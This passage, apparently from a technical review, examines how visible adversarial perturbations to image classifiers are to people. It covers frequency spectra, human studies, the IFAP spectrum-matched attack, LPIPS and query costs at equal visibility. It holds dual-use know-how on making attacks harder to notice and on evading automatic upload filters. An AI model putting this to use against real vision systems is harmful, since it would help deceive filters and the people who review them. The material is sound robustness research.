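| 122 cm | 7.1° | 2.0 per degree | 15.7 per degree |

Stepping back makes fine noise harder to see, but it moves a pattern of 14 cycles towards the peak of the curve. Enlarging the picture has the opposite effect. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to fill 10 degrees has no waves above 1.6 cycles per degree along a side, so even its finest noise lies in a range that people see well.

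### Equal length, different visibility

The table shows how the squared $\ell_2$ norm of three perturbations is spread over the spectrum when a 224-pixel image fills 10 degrees of visual angle. All three have the same norm. The first is noise with equal power at every frequency, the second is the same kind of noise restricted to the block at $r=1/8$, and the third has power proportional to $1/f^2$, like a typical photograph.

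| Cycles per image | Cycles per degree | Full-spectrum noise | Low-frequency noise | Photograph-like noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | Below 0.7 | 0.3% | 21% | 40% |
| 7 to 14 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.9% | 61% | 14% |
| 14 to 28 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 3.7% | 18% | 14% |
| 28 to 56 | 2.8 to 5.6 | 15% | 0% | 14% |
| 56 to 112 | 5.6 to 11.2 | 59% | 0% | 14% |
| Above 112 | Above 11.2 | 21% | 0% | 2% |

Full-spectrum noise has 80% of its squared length above 5.6 cycles per degree, well above the frequency to which the eye is most sensitive. The low-frequency noise has the same length in 1/64 of the coefficients, so each coefficient is on average 8 times as large. Most of this noise lies just below the frequency of peak sensitivity.

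The low-frequency attacks of Sharma and colleagues got past the ImageNet defences of 2017, but their perturbations were easier to see than unrestricted ones. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, the researchers found perturbations limited to 128 or fewer low-frequency coefficients per side clearly perceptible, but described unrestricted ones as imperceptible even at 32/255. The low-frequency patterns did not stop anyone from recognising the object. The researchers judged visibility from their own figures, without a panel of viewers, so this is weak evidence about how large the difference in visibility is.

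How much a numerical budget lets pixels change also depends on the coordinates in which the attacker applies it. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) limited the change to each DCT coefficient of 8×8 blocks instead of each pixel. A limit of 0.003 allowed pixel values to change by up to 0.122, or about 31/255. The researchers, again judging by their own inspection, reported that attacks in these coordinates left a visible repeating pattern.

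### What viewers noticed in controlled tests

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, ran a controlled test on three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels wide. Participants pressed a key to gradually strengthen a change, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Sen and colleagues kept the results from 42 of 68 participants, excluding those who failed trials with an obvious change. Most of the changes raised dark values and lowered light ones by the same amount on the 0–255 scale.

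| Photograph | Change | Values changed | Median step noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Box of 8×12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | Box of 101×101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All colours of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Box of 101×101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
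| Panda | All values | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | Noise following the gradient's signs | Nearly all | About 4 |

(The last figure is calculated from the median $\ell_1$ norm.)

No $\ell_p$ norm matches human vision. In the cat image, people noticed the change around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered change at 62. Both changes alter the same number of values, so at equal steps they have the same $\ell_p$ norm for every $p$. The earth mover's distance and a standard measure of structural similarity also failed to match human vision. Of the measures tested, the $\ell_3$ norm came closest, but it still varied a good deal between equally noticeable changes.

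The last two rows don't fit a simple account based on frequency. Moving every value towards mid-grey lowers the picture's contrast. This change is smooth within most regions, yet viewers noticed it later than the rough gradient noise. On the macaw, people saw the contrast change only at an $\ell_2$ norm about four times that at which they saw noise from projected gradient descent. Evidently, a smooth change that follows the picture's light and shade can be hard to see. An attack's low-frequency perturbations don't follow the light and shade and may look like blotches or ripples, so this result may not apply to them.

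The gradient noise became noticeable at about 4/255, far below the 16/255 at which Sharma and colleagues called unrestricted noise imperceptible. Participants could switch back to the original in place at any time, which makes small differences much easier to spot than seeing only the perturbed image.

Other studies of human viewers also find that norms are poor guides to what people see, or show how large a perturbation must be before people notice it. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people chose the 5 images closest to an original from a set of up to 20, and their ranking differed from the ranking by $\ell_1$ norm. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022), 50 people compared pairs of images and detected perturbations of size 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. If that size is an $\ell_2$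 norm on a 224×224-pixel image, the average change to each pixel value is less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

None of these experiments varied frequency while holding the norm fixed. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) could be extended to do so with little extra work. It asked 330 people whether images were perturbed, and included each image in its original form and at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Adding a second set of perturbations at the same budgets, restricted to low frequencies, would directly measure how frequency affects visibility.

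### Hiding noise in the picture's own texture

A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern of similar frequency, an effect called masking. For example, fine noise that stands out against a clear sky is hard to see on grass. A photograph has about the same total power in each octave, so if each octave masks noise in proportion to its power, noise is hardest to see when it is also spread equally over the octaves, as in the last column of the table of three perturbations.

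Yoshida and Okuda at Doshisha University use this idea in an attack named IFAP, for input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation. According to the university's January announcement, *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the attack first computes a perturbation from the model's gradients. It then takes the DCT and reshapes the perturbation so that its strength at every frequency follows the envelope of the photograph's spectrum. Earlier frequency-based attacks used one fixed mask for every image. Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects and textures. They report that the attacked images resembled the originals more closely than those from existing attacks and survived JPEG compression and blurring better.

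It is unsurprising that the noise survives compression, since photograph-like noise has much of its magnitude at low frequencies, which JPEG and blurring preserve. The claim about human vision is less secure, because the announcement relies on automatic similarity scores and reports no human ratings. The researchers devised one of these scores, which measures how closely the noise's spectrum matches the image's. The method enforces that match, so a high score shows that the constraint worked but is little evidence of what people notice.

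There are two reasons to expect some of this noise to be visible. First, at equal $\ell_2$ norm, photograph-like noise has about four times as much power between 1.4 and 2.8 cycles per degree as full-spectrum noise, so it stays hidden only if the photograph masks it. Second, masking is local. If the envelope comes from the spectrum of the whole image, as the announcement suggests, a photograph of a meadow under a clear sky may receive meadow-like noise in the sky, where nothing hides it.

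### Distances that imitate human judgement

Some researchers replace pixel norms with distances computed by a neural network. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It passes both images through an image classifier, scales the activations at each position of each layer to length 1, weights them by the size of the layer and joins them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

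$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether LPIPS predicts what people notice. Viewers saw two images for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank screen, and said whether they were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. Viewers called identical images different only 4.1% of the time. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers, well above that of the $\ell_2$ distance. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network did better than $\ell_2$.

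The correlation is between averages for each attack and strength, so it does not show that LPIPS is accurate for a single image. Sen and colleagues found that another network-based distance, measured in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, did worse than any of their other measures. When people could just notice each perturbation on the macaw, noise from projected gradient descent was about seven times as far from the original by this distance as scattered red dots were. An attack on a network is designed to change its output, so it probably changes the last layer much more than its visibility would suggest. LPIPS also uses earlier layers and normalises them.

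Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks included one that changes JPEG coefficients, but none limited to low frequencies. It is an open question whether LPIPS scores for faint ripples match human judgments.

Calibrating attacks by visibility also changes how robust a model looks. Laidlaw and colleagues used their viewers' answers to limit the size of different attacks so that they were about equally noticeable. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a network adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 55.7% of images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but 10.8% under the JPEG attack and 3.7% under $\ell_2$ attacks at comparable visibility.

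### Recognising objects through noise

People can see noise in a picture and still recognise what the picture shows. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured how well 14 people and 76 networks recognised objects in noisy pictures. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, reduced them to 20% of their contrast and added random noise at four strengths, in one octave of spatial frequency at a time. The seven octaves were centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. For each octave, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to these thresholds and called it the observer's channel.

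The human channel was centred on 39.6 cycles per image and was one octave wide, covering about 28 to 56 cycles. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide. The reported curve for a ResNet-50 has almost the same centre, 39 cycles, but is about 4 octaves wide, so it extends from about 10 cycles to beyond the highest frequency the image can hold along a side. Noise at 10 to 28 cycles can therefore disrupt the network while a person still recognises the object easily. This fits the finding that low-frequency attacks leave pictures recognisable.

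The exact width of the human curve is uncertain. The fitted parameters imply that the averaged human data crossed the 50% threshold in only two of the seven octaves, those centred on 28 and 56 cycles, and two points can't determine a curve's height and width. Fitting each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves, still well below that of any network.

Subramanian and colleagues also report that stronger adversarial training widened the channel, making networks less like people. Among the adversarially trained networks, the channel's properties accounted for 66% of the differences in accuracy under an attack with a very large $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. At a budget of 4/255, the correlation between channel width and accuracy was no longer significant, probably because even weak adversarial training was enough to resist the smaller attack. The widening may also reflect the reduced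 contrast of the test images. Adversarially trained networks often do badly at low contrast, and if a network starts close to 50% accuracy, a little noise in any octave is enough to push it below 50%. Subramanian and colleagues also tried thresholds relative to each network's starting accuracy and found similar channels, but only for some of the networks.

### Comparing query counts at equal visibility

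Researchers usually compare attacks' query counts at the same norm. If people notice low-frequency perturbations more easily, an attacker who wants to avoid notice has to make them smaller, which takes more queries. In the linear model used earlier to estimate the savings, halving the norm quadruples the number of queries, because a smaller perturbation has to align more closely with the gradient. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50, cutting Square Attack's $\ell_\infty$ budget 3.2-fold raised the number of queries 8.9-fold, close to the 10-fold increase the model predicts.

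By the same rule, the low-frequency boundary attack loses its 3.6-fold saving if its perturbations must be 1.9 times shorter to be equally hard to see. The low-frequency version of NES loses its 1.8-fold saving at a factor of 1.3. Nobody in the studies above measured the factor for these attacks, so it isn't known whether the savings remain. The factor would also vary with the image and viewing distance, and a very smooth change in brightness might need no reduction.

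Patterns that need very few queries may also be visible. The procedural noise that fooled networks on most images had a budget of 16/255, four times the level at which viewers noticed gradient noise on the panda. Square Attack, at a budget of 0.05, changes blocks by about 13/255, and viewers noticed the large box at 12/255 on the cat and 6/255 on the panda.

Visibility matters only if someone looks at the image. An automatic filter that receives thousands of uploads may never show them to a person, and then the best attack is the one that needs the fewest queries, however odd its images look. When people do check the images, they rarely have the originals for comparison, so tests that show both versions overstate how often people would notice an attack.
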